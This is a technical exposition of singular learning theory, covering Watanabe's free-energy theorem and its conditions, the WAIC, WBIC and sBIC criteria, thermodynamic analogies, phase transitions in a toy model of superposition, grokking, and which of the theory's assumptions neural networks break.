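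The data shift a away from zero by about n^(−1/6), and the random gain in log-likelihood grows like n^(1/3). With a million observations, that gain averages about 50, much more than the λ log n penalty, which would be 3.5 if the theorem applied with λ = 1/4. The prediction error, measured from the best parameter's loss, scales as n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. For the ordinary posterior it is negative, because averaging over a can predict better than any single a when the truth lies outside the model.

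### Why the bounded term is not Gaussian

The limit ξ is Gaussian, but the free energy contains the logarithm of an integral of its exponential. For y = abx with a uniform prior on the square, one can do the integral. Let G be the standard normal variable that the sum of xᵢεᵢ/√n approaches. The bounded term tends to

0.47 − ½G².

In the limit, it cannot exceed 0.47 but has no lower bound, so its distribution is far from a bell curve. A regular model has a similar term, with half the sum of the squares of d normal variables in place of ½G².

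A singular model can have a more complicated one. Take y = a sin(bx) plus noise, with b between 1 and 2 and a true function of zero. The optimal set is the line a = 0, along which b is free, and λ = 1/2 with m = 1. Each frequency b picks up its own pattern in the noise, so there is a standard normal variable G(b) for every b. The bounded term tends to

−log ∫ C(b) e^(½G(b)²) db,

where C(b) depends on the prior and the size of the sine wave. This averages over a whole curve of correlated variables, and in general no finite set of them determines the result.

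In the same example, fitting a and b by maximum likelihood improves the log-likelihood by half the largest G(b)², because the fitted frequency is the one that best matches the noise. In regular models this improvement averages d/2. Watanabe notes that it is much larger in singular models, so the theorem's first term must use the loss at a truly optimal parameter rather than the fitted one.

The posterior is not close to normal either. For y = abx, it continues to cover a shrinking cross, which no ellipse approximates. Pepin Lehalleur notes in slides that the posterior's limiting shape is much harder to state than in the regular case and depends on a resolution.

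### The conditions in full

When the truth lies outside the model, w₀ denotes a best parameter, f becomes log [p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)], and the loss at w₀ replaces Sₙ. Watanabe's 2012 paper then lists four conditions:

1. The parameter set W is closed, bounded and has an interior, and finitely many analytic inequalities define it.
2. The prior is a product φ₁φ₂, where φ₁ ≥ 0 is analytic and φ₂ > 0 has derivatives of every order.
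3. For some s ≥ 6, the map from w to the function f(·, w) is analytic on an open set containing W, with values in the space of functions whose s-th absolute moment under q is finite.
4. There are constants ε, c > 0 such that E[f(X, w)] ≥ c E[f(X, w)²] whenever K(w) ≤ ε.

The paper also assumes that the interior of W contains a best parameter, and that all best parameters give the same distribution. Troiani and Murfet (2026) observe in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that Condition 4 already implies the second assumption, because the second moment of f must be zero wherever K is zero.

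*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) explains why several of these conditions are needed. The parameter set must be bounded because infinity often acts as a further singularity. For example, if b is unbounded in y = a sin(bx), the sine wave can fit the noise at ever higher frequencies, and no maximum likelihood estimate exists.

The prior needs an analytic factor because a merely smooth prior can vanish too quickly. Watanabe's example is a prior that behaves like e^(−1/w²) near a true parameter of zero. If K = w², the penalty then grows like 2√n instead of ½ log n. With 10,000 observations, 2√n is 200 and ½ log n is about 4.6. The generalisation error also falls like 1/√n instead of 1/n.

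The moment index s varies between papers because different proofs require different values. Watanabe needs s ≥ 6 to expand the generalisation error, and assumes s ≥ 8 in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010). Troiani and Murfet state the free-energy theorem with s ≥ 2. They also require the prior to give positive probability to the parameters with 0 < K ≤ ε for every ε > 0, since otherwise ζ may have no pole.

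A model that is not analytic in one set of coordinates can sometimes be analytic in another. The log-likelihood ratio of the mixture a p₁ + (1 − a) p₂ is not analytic at a = 0, but it becomes analytic when Watanabe rewrites the weights as α² and β², with (α, β) on the unit circle. Whether a change of coordinates can restore analyticity is a harder question for networks with ReLU units.

### From the free energy to λ/n

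The expected generalisation error equals the expected increase in Fₙ from one more observation, minus the entropy of the true distribution. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n, the second theorem seems to follow immediately from the first.

It does not, because the first theorem only says that the remainder is bounded. A remainder that alternated between 0 and 1 would satisfy it and would change by 1 at every step, far more than λ/n. The 1999 paper therefore made only a conditional statement: if the generalisation error has an expansion of the expected form, it must be

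λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n) + smaller terms.

For a²b² with n = 10,000, the second term lowers the predicted error by about a fifth.

Watanabe's 2007 paper supplies the missing proof that n times the generalisation error converges in distribution and that its mean converges to a constant c. The mean error at sample size n is therefore about c/n, and these errors add up to about c log n. The free-energy theorem shows that this sum grows as λ log n, so c = λ.

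The 2010 paper on the renormalizable condition derives the value λ/n directly, as the difference between two terms. For one parameter drawn from the posterior, t = nK has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) e^(−t + √t ξ). Integrating by parts over t shows that the mean of t is λ plus half the mean of √t ξ. Averaged over data sets, this second part tends to a number ν, the singular fluctuation, so a single random draw has an expected excess loss of (λ + ν)/n. Averaging the predictions of many draws reduces this loss by half the posterior variance of the log-likelihood. An integration by parts over the Gaussian process shows that this reduction is ν/n, which leaves λ/n.

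With inverse temperature β, the expected error is [(λ − ν)/β + ν]/n. The ν terms cancel only for the ordinary posterior, where β = 1, so at other temperatures λ alone does not determine the error. In a regular, realizable model, λ and ν both equal d/2, so the error is d/(2n) at every temperature. Watanabe's criterion WAIC uses ν to estimate prediction error from the training data.

After 100 tosses of a fair coin, with a uniform prior on its bias, the Bayesian prediction has an expected error of 0.0049, close to the theorem's value of λ/n = 0.0050. For the network of two tanh units with a true function of zero, the theorem gives an expected error of 2/(3n), a third of that for a regular model with four parameters.

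### Which tools each step needs

| Step | Mathematics needed to follow the proof | What a user can take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Put K in normal crossing form | Charts and Jacobians | Hironaka's proof |
| Continue ζ and find its poles | Basic complex analysis | Uniqueness of the continuation |
| Turn poles into a density | Inverse Mellin transform | The decay of ζ for large \|z\| |
| Locate the density in parameter space | Schwartz distributions | The expansion of δ(t − K) |
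| Turn the density into a free energy | Laplace transform, gamma function | Nothing, since it takes one substitution |
| Replace K with Kₙ | Weak convergence of random functions | Convergence of ξₙ to a Gaussian process |
| Obtain λ/n | Integration by parts, convergence of means | The moment bounds |

Complex analysis is the quickest of these subjects to learn, because the integrals for powers of one variable contain most of the idea. Weak convergence and Schwartz distributions take longer. Someone who wants only the averaged free energy can skip both, since the two inequalities of 1999 replace the Gaussian process and an ordinary density replaces δ(t − K). *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* uses distributions, but *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) gives a probabilistic alternative that makes no approximation at finite n and recovers Watanabe's expansion in the limit.

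No general proof, however, can establish that a particular model meets the conditions. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* notes that verifying them often means working in the transformed coordinates, which requires knowing something about the resolution. Realizability removes the hardest part of this work because it implies relatively finite variance.

Once the conditions hold, one can use the free-energy theorem without repeating its proof. Troiani and Murfet did this for the Solomonoff distribution, in which a string of data is more probable the more short programs produce it. They constructed a program that samples a parameter to ever finer precision while it generates data, and showed that the program's probability for any data set is within a factor of 5.2 of Zₙ. The comparison requires that the model's probabilities change with w at a bounded rate and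 never fall below some fixed positive number, so that their logarithms also change at a bounded rate. They then used Watanabe's theorem to derive an upper bound on the code length that includes λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

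## What does the theory add to Bayesian model comparison?

A statistician comparing Bayesian models may want the one that will best predict the next observation, which has the lowest generalisation loss, or the one that gave the highest probability to all the data so far, which has the lowest free energy. These can be different models, because the free energy adds up the losses from predicting each of the n observations in turn, starting from the prior alone. It therefore includes the poor early predictions that a vague prior causes. Making the prior for one regular parameter ten times wider adds about log 10 = 2.3 to the free energy, but it barely changes the next prediction once n is large.

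For regular models, two criteria from the 1970s estimate these quantities by counting parameters. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds d/n to the average training loss to estimate the loss on new data, and BIC estimates the free energy. For singular models, counting parameters gives wrong estimates and λ is usually unknown, so Watanabe's criteria, WAIC and WBIC, instead use averages computed from posterior samples.

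### WAIC and the singular fluctuation

Let E_w denote an average over the posterior. The Bayesian training loss is

Tₙ = −(1/n) Σ log E_w[p(Xᵢ|w)].

It is usually too optimistic, because the same data shaped the posterior. To correct it, take the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w) for each observation and call the sum of these n variances V. Then

WAIC = Tₙ + V/n.

Some software reports this number multiplied by 2n.

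The singular fluctuation ν is half the average of V over data sets, in the limit of large n. In the realizable case with β = 1, the expected error is λ/n on new data, as derived earlier, and (λ − 2ν)/n on the training data. The training error is lower because each posterior draw partly fits the noise in the training data.

Subtracting the average training loss from the average generalization loss cancels λ and leaves 2ν/n. V/n, where V is the functional variance, has the same average, so adding it to the training loss corrects the difference on average without requiring λ or ν. In a regular, realizable model 2ν = d, which gives AIC's correction of d/n.

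Watanabe illustrated this with a tanh network that had three hidden units and 18 parameters. He used 100 data sets of 200 observations each, generated by a network with one hidden unit. The error averaged 0.0264 on new data and −0.0511 on the training data, while WAIC, measured from the same baseline, averaged 0.0278. He estimated λ at 5.6 and ν at 7.9, whereas both would be 9 in a regular model with 18 parameters. Adding d/n = 0.09 to the training error would have given 0.039, about 50% above the actual average on new data.

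The deviance information criterion, a popular earlier method, did far worse in the same experiment, with an average of −35.1. It evaluates the likelihood at the posterior mean of the parameters, which can lie far from every good parameter. For example, if the model is y = abx and the true function is y = x, the posterior covers both branches of the hyperbola ab = 1. With a symmetric prior, the posterior mean is a = b = 0, which predicts zero everywhere.

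### Where cross-validation and WAIC part ways

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the same loss by predicting each observation from a posterior fitted to the others. Watanabe proved that it differs from WAIC by a term of order only 1/n² when β = 1. The proof writes both in terms of one function,

H(α) = (1/n) Σ log E_w[p(Xᵢ|w)^α].

The cross-validation loss is H(−1), and WAIC is H″(0) − H(1). Their Taylor expansions around 0 agree through the third derivative of H, and they differ by about a twelfth of the fourth derivative. The correlation between the cross-validation loss and WAIC was 0.996 across the 100 data sets of the network experiment.

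Neither reliably estimates the error on a particular data set. The cross-validation error and the true generalisation error add up to 2λ/n, apart from smaller terms, so when one is unusually low the other is unusually high. Their correlation in the experiment was −0.85. The errors move in opposite directions because noise that resembles a signal makes the model look good on the sample and pulls its predictions away from the truth.

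Fitting n separate posteriors takes a lot of computation, so most people use importance sampling. They draw from the full posterior once and weight each draw by 1/p(Xᵢ|w), which removes the influence of observation i. The cross-validation loss is (1/n) Σ log E_w[1/p(Xᵢ|w)]. This estimate can be unreliable because a few draws can have very large weights.

Ordinary linear regression with a flat prior and known noise variance 1 shows when this happens. The leverage h of an observation, which lies between 0 and 1, is the posterior variance of the fitted value there. For large t, the chance that a weight exceeds t falls roughly like t^(−1/h), so the weights have infinite variance once h reaches 1/2. The usual diagnostic, which Aki Vehtari, Andrew Gelman and Jonah Gabry popularised in 2017, fits a Pareto distribution to the largest weights and reports its shape parameter, k. In this example k equals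 h. A common rule is to distrust the result when k exceeds 0.7 and refit the model without that observation.

WAIC avoids the unstable weights, but it also fails for influential observations. Suppose an observation lies one unit from the fitted line. With h = 0.1, its exact leave-one-out loss is 0.608 and its contribution to WAIC is 0.607, both without the constant ½ log 2π. With h = 0.8, the figures are 3.30 and 1.69. This failure does not show up as an infinite variance, so it is worth checking whether a single observation contributes much of V.

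### Why the temperature is 1/log n

The free energy is harder to estimate, because it involves an integral over the whole prior. Define

F(β) = −log ∫ e^(−βnLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where nLₙ(w) is the negative log-likelihood of the sample. F(0) is zero and F(1) is the free energy. The derivative of F at β is the mean of nLₙ under the tempered posterior, so the free energy equals the average of that mean over all β from 0 to 1. One can estimate it by sampling at many temperatures, which is accurate but slow.

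The tempered mean falls steadily as β rises, so exactly one temperature gives the free energy by itself. Watanabe found what that temperature is for large n. Tempering replaces n with nβ in the earlier integrals. If we ignore noise and logarithmic corrections, t = nβK then has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) e^(−t), whose mean is λ. The mean of nK is therefore λ/β, and

mean of nLₙ ≈ nSₙ + λ/β.

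To leading order, the free energy is nSₙ + λ log n, and the mean of nLₙ under the posterior tempered at inverse temperature β is nSₙ + λ/β. The two agree when β = 1/log n, whatever λ is. WBIC is the mean of nLₙ at that β, and it can be estimated with a single sampling run.

The same formula also gives λ. Subtracting the mean nLₙ at one temperature from the mean at another removes the unknown nSₙ, and dividing the result by the corresponding difference in 1/β gives λ. The usual estimate of λ for trained networks is a version of WBIC restricted to the neighbourhood of the trained weights.

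Watanabe tried both uses on a linear network with six inputs and six outputs whose true map had rank 3. In 100 data sets of 500 observations each, WBIC was lowest for the correct rank every time. The estimates of λ averaged 13.44 for the rank-3 model (exact value 13.5) and 16.53 for the rank-6 model (exact value 17).

### Both criteria on a model with two weights

The regression y = abx with a true function of zero is simple enough to calculate in full. In this example, a and b have independent uniform priors on [−1, 1], n = 10,000, and the inputs are scaled so that their squares average 1. The model depends only on c = ab, whose prior density is ½ log(1/|c|), so every integral is over one variable. The data enter almost entirely through G = Σxᵢyᵢ/√n, a standard normal variable that measures how much the noise correlates with the inputs by chance.

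| G | Free energy | WBIC | BIC with d = 2 | n × WAIC | n × true error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 3.49 | 9.21 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 3.09 | 8.71 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.87 | 7.21 | −0.94 | 1.70 |

The first four columns of results are given relative to nSₙ, the score of a rival model that has no parameters and predicts pure noise. A positive entry therefore favours the rival, which is the true model here. WBIC is within one unit of the free energy in each row, while BIC is more than six units too high.

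At G = 2 the free energy and WBIC still favour the rival, but WAIC favours the larger model, even though its real predictions are worse than in the other two rows. More data would not fix this, because n × WAIC approaches 1 − G²/2 as n grows, and this limit is negative for about 16 per cent of data sets. AIC has the same weakness in regular models. The free energy is better for identifying the true model. For that purpose, Watanabe recommends the Jeffreys prior when some finite model is true, because singular models then no longer receive a smaller complexity penalty. He advises against it when every candidate is only an approximation.

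### How accurate WBIC is

WBIC matches the free energy only to leading order. Watanabe proved that WBIC also contains a random term of order √(log n). In the realizable case, the standard deviation of this term is below √(λ log n / 2) for large n. The noise enters the tempered likelihood with a factor √β, and dividing by β = 1/log n turns this factor into 1/√β = √(log n).

The random term vanishes if its positive and negative contributions cancel. For y = abx, the contributions from the quadrants where ab is positive cancel those from the quadrants where ab is negative. Contributions also cancel in every linear network of the kind he tested, so that experiment was favourable. They do not cancel for a normal distribution whose mean cannot be negative, if the true mean is zero. The random term then has a standard deviation of about 0.40√(log n), or 1.2 with 10,000 observations.

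WBIC also has a systematic error. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, showed that the expected WBIC is nSₙ + λ log n − ν, with ν taken at the tempered posterior's temperature. Imai gives WBIC the opposite sign to Watanabe's, so "overestimation" in the title refers to the log marginal likelihood, which means that the estimate of the free energy is too low.

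Imai tested a mixture of two normal distributions, with unknown means and weight, on data from a single standard normal. In this case, λ = 3/4.

| Estimate of the free energy | n = 50 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 74.32 | 288.84 |
| WBIC | 73.36 | 287.81 |
| WBIC plus estimated ν | 73.90 | 288.40 |

The correction removes a little over half of the error. Imai's theorem covers only the terms nSₙ + λ log n, so it does not determine the sign of the total error. In the two-weight example WBIC is too high, mainly because m = 2 gives the free energy a −log log n term that WBIC lacks.

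The prior can matter more than either effect. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) compared WBIC with slower methods on regular models and a normal mixture, and found that WBIC tends to overestimate the marginal likelihood, especially with small samples or vague priors. The paper's simplest model, a normal distribution with unknown mean and a prior of variance v centred at zero, shows why. With 50 observations that average exactly zero, raising v from 10 to 1,000 increases the true penalty from 3.11 to 5.41, but increases the WBIC penalty only from 1.94 to 1.96. Widening the prior changes a term that does not grow with n, and WBIC captures almost none of that change.

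Whether such errors spoil a comparison depends on whether they cancel. Friel and colleagues compared two regressions on the strength of 42 pine specimens and found that the estimates of both log marginal likelihoods were about 1.8 too high. The estimated ratio of the marginal likelihoods, which is used to choose between the models, was 4,469, close to the exact value of 4,554. With priors carrying as much information as one observation, WBIC agreed with the best methods to two decimal places on a diabetes data set of 532 women. But on the pine data, priors meant to carry the same amount of information gave a ratio of 4.5 when the exact value was 10. I would not read these results as tests of singular models.

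### Averaging over the possible truths

A statistician who knows the exact coefficients can avoid WBIC's random term, but which coefficient is right depends on the unknown true distribution. A mixture of two normals with known variance, for example, has λ = 3/4 if the truth is a single normal and 3/2 if it is a real mixture, and the number of components is what the statistician wants to find out. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, found in simulations that the difference matters even for samples of 50 to 100. The penalty grew by 1.49 per unit of log n for data from a real mixture and by 0.81 for data from a single normal.

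Estimating the truth first and looking up its λ does not work, because λ jumps at the singular cases. A fitted mixture almost never has exactly one component, so the lookup would nearly always return 3/2. Drton and Plummer average over the possibilities instead. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the maximised log-likelihoods of the one-component and two-component models. The approximate marginal likelihoods are

L₁ = e^(ℓ₁) n^(−1/2), L₂₁ = e^(ℓ₂) n^(−3/4), L₂₂ = e^(ℓ₂) n^(−3/2),

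where L₂₁ scores the mixture as if one component were the truth and L₂₂ as if two were. The mixture's final score L₂ is a weighted average of these, with the models' own scores as weights:

L₂ = (L₁L₂₁ + L₂L₂₂)/(L₁ + L₂).

L₂ appears on both sides of this equation, which is quadratic and has exactly one positive solution. The logarithm of that solution is the singular Bayesian information criterion, or sBIC. With more than two nested models, one solves a similar quadratic for each, from the smallest upwards.

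Suppose n = 200 and the second component improves the log-likelihood by 1. BIC favours the single normal by 74 to 1, and sBIC by only 2 to 1. sBIC's penalty on the mixture is 4.36, close to the 3.97 that λ = 3/4 would give. If the improvement is 10 instead, sBIC's penalty rises to 7.65, close to BIC's 7.95, because the data now support two components. For regular models, sBIC and BIC are identical.

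Under Drton and Plummer's assumptions, sBIC's error stays bounded as n grows, while WBIC's can grow like √(log n). But sBIC requires λ and m for every model paired with every smaller model that might be true. This is one reason statisticians still derive exact coefficients. Suzuki and colleagues give sBIC as an application of their formulas for test questions.

Where no formula for λ exists, upper bounds can be used instead. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) proposes estimating the missing values by simulation. The variable t = nβK has both mean and variance λ, so λ can be estimated from one sampling run as β² times the variance of the log-likelihood under the tempered posterior. For the two-normal mixture, where λ is 0.75, the estimates averaged 0.84 with 50 simulated observations and 0.76 with 1,000. Single estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.14 at both sizes,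 since the spread shrinks only like 1/√(log n). Averaging over many simulated data sets reduces the spread much faster.

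## Can statistical physics replace the algebraic geometry?

A physicist can derive most of the formulas that practitioners use without resolving a singularity, and the derivation takes only a page or two. It starts from the Boltzmann distribution, which gives a state x with energy E(x) a probability proportional to e^(−βE(x)), where β is the inverse temperature. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) defines this distribution for any finite set of states and any real-valued function on that set, so the energy need not be physical.

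### The dictionary

As before, let Lₙ(w) be the average of −log p(Xᵢ|w) over the sample. The posterior is proportional to φ(w) e^(−nLₙ(w)), which is a Boltzmann distribution with Lₙ as the energy and n as the inverse temperature. When n is small, the posterior spreads over many parameters, as a hot system spreads over many states, and as n grows it settles near the minima of the loss.

| Physics | Bayesian learning |
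|---|---|
| State | Parameter w |
| Energy | Average loss Lₙ(w) |
| Inverse temperature | Sample size n |
| Partition function | Marginal likelihood Zₙ |
| Free energy divided by temperature | Fₙ = −log Zₙ |
| Mean energy | Expected loss on the next observation |
| Entropy | Logarithm of the share of the prior that fits the data |
| Heat capacity | Learning coefficient λ |

In *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, LaMont and Wiggins (2017) added heat capacity, the rate at which mean energy rises with temperature, to this older analogy. The expected loss on new data is L₀ + λ/n, where L₀ is the best possible loss. With temperature T = 1/n, this becomes L₀ + λT, so the heat capacity is λ. LaMont and Wiggins write it as γ/2 and call γ the learning coefficient, so their γ is 2λ.

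The equipartition theorem from statistical physics gives the same values as the algebraic geometry in simple cases. Each direction in which the energy is quadratic contributes T/2 to the mean energy, which matches the 1/(2n) that each parameter of a regular model adds to the prediction error. An energy of w⁴ contributes T/4, and the geometry likewise gives λ = 1/4 for K = w⁴.

*Learning Capacity* (2023) measures a model's effective dimension with the heat capacity, which depends on how fast the test loss falls as the training set grows. For instance, if the loss of Bayesian predictions falls by 0.001 when n goes from 1,000 to 2,000, λ is about 2.

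At small n, the heat capacity can be far from λ. For a normal distribution with d unknown means and a prior worth N₀ observations, LaMont and Wiggins derive a heat capacity of (d/2)/(1 + N₀/n)². When n = N₀, this is a quarter of d/2, because the prior still largely determines the parameters. For a mixture of two exponential distributions with three free parameters and 100 observations, they computed a heat capacity of 1.5 when the data came from two components and 0.61 when they came from one.

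Adding data is not quite the same as cooling a physical system, because cooling leaves the energy function unchanged, whereas each new observation changes Lₙ. This affects how one can measure λ. Under the ordinary posterior, the mean of Lₙ exceeds Sₙ by (λ − ν)/n on average, where ν is the singular fluctuation. In a regular, realizable model this excess is zero, so one cannot get the heat capacity from the mean training loss. WBIC's temperature avoids the problem, because λ is then multiplied by log n and ν is not. Imai estimates λ from the variance of the log-likelihood, just as physicists calculate a system's heat capacity from the size of its energy fluctuations.

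### Energy against entropy

The same dictionary shows how two regions of parameter space compete for the posterior. Suppose that the lowest loss in a region is L and its local coefficient is λ. The parameters whose loss is about L + ε have a prior mass of order ε^λ, and the data give each of them a likelihood of about e^(−n(L + ε)). The product of the two is largest at ε = λ/n. Substituting that value and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy,

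F ≈ nL + λ log n + c,

where c stays bounded as n grows. The first term is the energy, and the second is the entropy cost of having to land in a small target. Each region's share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−F), so two regions A and B have equal shares when

n(L_A − L_B) = (λ_B − λ_A) log n + c_B − c_A.

Let A be the simpler region, with L = 0.50 and λ = 2, and let B be more accurate and more complex, with L = 0.48 and λ = 6. If the constants are equal, the condition becomes 0.02n = 4 log n, and the solution is n ≈ 1,457. (There is another solution near n = 1, where the approximation means nothing.)

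| n | F for A | F for B | Share of the posterior in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 513.8 | 521.4 | 0.05% |
| 1,300 | 664.3 | 667.0 | 6% |
| 1,457 | 743.1 | 743.1 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 814.8 | 812.3 | 92% |
| 2,000 | 1,015.2 | 1,005.6 | 99.99% |

The posterior moves because the energy term grows in proportion to n and the entropy term only in proportion to log n. If B had both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, it would hold most of the posterior from the start, unless its constant was much larger.

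The constants matter at this scale. Giving B a tenth of the prior mass adds 2.3 to its free energy and delays the crossing by about 130 observations. Random variation in the data has a larger effect. If B reproduces the truth, the difference in log-likelihood between A and B has a variance of about 0.04 per observation. Over 1,457 observations, that gives a standard deviation of 7.6, enough to move the crossing by roughly 440 observations in either direction.

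### When is a crossing a phase transition?

Hohm defines a phase transition as a discontinuity that appears only when the number of components goes to infinity. At a first-order transition, the free energy per component is continuous but its derivative jumps. A bucket of water has finitely many molecules, about 10²⁵, so strictly its free energy is smooth even at the freezing point, but the derivative changes so sharply there that nobody could tell the change from a jump.

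In the example above, the mean loss falls from about 0.50 to 0.48, like the jump in a first-order transition, but B's share takes about 250 observations to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. More data cannot sharpen this change, because the crossing happens at a fixed n, but a larger model could. If the differences in loss and in λ were both 100 times as large, the crossing would stay at n = 1,457 and the change would take two or three observations.

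People who train networks use the term "phase transition" even more loosely, often for any sudden drop in a loss curve. In an online comment, Murfet wrote that the shift in the posterior as n changes is a first-order transition in the physicists' sense, but that the drop during training has no agreed formal definition and belongs more to the theory of dynamical systems. The data set stays the same during training, so n does not change.

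### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of transition in one small network. Nelson Elhage and colleagues had introduced the network in 2022 to study how a model stores more features than it has dimensions. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, it compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

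f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Only one input is nonzero at a time, and its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The matrix W has six columns, one per input, that can be drawn as arrows in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, meaning that its gradient is zero there. In a pentagon, for example, five arrows point to the corners and the sixth input has no effect on the output. In a variant of the pentagon, a positive bias makes the sixth output a constant 1/12, that input's average.

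| Critical point | Loss | Theoretical λ | Estimated λ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1111 | Unknown | 5.3 (0.04) |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon with positive bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

Each theoretical value of λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. The network has 18 parameters. Rotating the hexagon does not change the function, which leaves 17 such directions, so λ = 17/2. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also move freely, which removes three more directions and gives λ = 14/2. The estimates come from sampling with a step size chosen by hand for each group of critical points. With one fixed step size, some estimates for squares were negative.

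Chen and colleagues then predicted the sample size n at which the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They approximated the constants by the prior density at each polygon and got n ≈ 601. Without the constants, the same equation gives about 445, so about a quarter of the predicted value depends on terms that the theory does not supply. When they sampled the posterior for ten data sets at each sample size, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700.

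This agreement holds only if the sampler used the full squared error. The losses in the prediction are full squared errors, but the likelihood printed in the paper is proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²). Halving the losses to match that likelihood would move the crossing to about 1,320.

Training runs also paused at these critical points, and each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. Chen and colleagues proposed that whenever training moves from one region to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size, and they called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their free-energy curves supported it for six of the eight moves they saw and were inconclusive for the other two.

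The two kinds of transition often happen separately, which the hypothesis allows. None of the training runs moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although this is the best-supported posterior transition. Some runs moved from the pentagon to its variant with a positive bias while training on 1,000 observations. At that sample size, the formula gives the plain pentagon about 30 times as much posterior probability as the variant, and the variant overtakes it only near n = 1,590.

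### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. The usual test problem is addition modulo a prime. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a larger λ to a generalising solution with a smaller one, the reverse of the change in the toy model. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, the one with the smaller λ has the lower free energy at every large n, so the two free energies do not cross in that range. The formula ranks the solutions but cannot predict when training will move between them. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat the timing as a separate question about optimisation.

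In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (December 2025) tried to predict the timing of grokking with another idea from physics, Arrhenius's law, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to the energy barrier that the molecules must cross. Lakkapragada hypothesised that the time from memorisation to generalisation depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two.

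He trained 500 networks to add modulo 53, each on a random 40 per cent of the 2,809 possible sums, and 168 grokked. For these, he estimated λ before and after grokking and plotted the logarithm of the delay against the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped downwards, which he considered consistent with the hypothesis, but the R² was low. The formula as printed predicts an upward slope if the effective temperature is positive, so even the sign may not match. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, and he called that test inconclusive.

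The analogy is also incomplete, because Arrhenius's law uses the height of the barrier between two states and the experiment measured only the difference between the states. A reaction can release a lot of energy and still be very slow. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barriers as future work.

Physical intuition helps explain another of his experiments. He fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 data points and obtained estimates of λ well below half the number of coefficients. The small-sample effect that LaMont and Wiggins describe is a better explanation for these low estimates than the one he suggested. The 500 observations barely constrain most of the coefficients, which therefore add little to the heat capacity. He suggested that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes the model singular, but it is still regular because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole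 interval.

### What the physics leaves unproved

The energy-entropy argument assumes that the prior mass near a minimum follows a power law. Physicists often make such assumptions and check them by experiment, but Watanabe proved this one for analytic K using Hironaka's theorem. The toy model is a weak test of whether the proof is needed, because the pentagon and hexagon have quadratic minima apart from their flat directions, so neither needs a resolution of singularities. At the square, the second derivatives of the loss depend on the direction of approach, so the loss is not analytic there and Watanabe's theorem does not apply. Chen and colleagues had to use an estimate of λ for the square in their free-energy curves.

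Physics also gives few exact coefficients. The scaling argument for two tanh units, for example, gave only an upper bound.

The log log n term is also easy to miss. LaMont and Wiggins took the singular free energy from Watanabe but left this term out, so their formula has the heat capacity approaching λ with an error of order 1/n. For K = a²b², where λ = 1/2, the error shrinks like 1/log n instead, and the averaged partition function gives a heat capacity of 0.40 at n = 10,000 and only 0.43 at n = 1,000,000.

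Finally, the derivation replaces the random loss Lₙ with its average, so it cannot show whether the relatively finite variance condition holds. When the condition fails, the random part of the free energy can grow faster than λ log n.

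## Which of the theory's assumptions do neural networks break?

Neural networks violate or only barely satisfy most of the conditions behind Watanabe's theorems. Some violations leave λ undefined. With others, λ is still defined, but the proof that it controls the free energy no longer applies. Even when the free-energy theorem holds, it describes a Bayesian posterior, which training does not produce.

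| Assumption | Where the theory uses it | Status for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic log-likelihood | Hironaka's theorem, division by √K | Holds for smooth activations; partly repairable for ReLU |
| Compact parameter set | A finite number of charts | Harmless unless the best weights are infinite |
| Independent data | Central limit theorem | Partly repaired |
| Realizability or relatively finite variance | Keeping the random term bounded | Unknown on real data |
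| n → ∞ with d fixed | Neglecting the bounded term | Broken, with no general repair |
| Learning by Bayes' rule | Every theorem | Broken, with partial results |
| w* is a local minimum | Definition of the LLC | Broken at saddles |

### Corners, infinite weights and dependent data

Analyticity causes less trouble than one might expect. Tanh, softmax and the GELU and SiLU activations found in many recent language models are all analytic. ReLU has a corner at zero, so ReLU networks need a separate argument. Take the model y = ReLU(x − b) plus noise of variance 1, with x uniform between −1 and 1 and a true b of 0. For small b,

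K(b) = b²/4 − b³/6 if b > 0, and K(b) = b²/4 + |b|³/12 if b < 0.

The third derivative jumps at b = 0, so K is not analytic. But K is a polynomial on each side of b = 0, with λ = 1/2, so the volume law still holds. The same reasoning works whenever finitely many analytic inequalities cut the parameter space into pieces and K extends analytically from each piece to slightly beyond its edge. The overall λ is then the smallest of the pieces' exponents.

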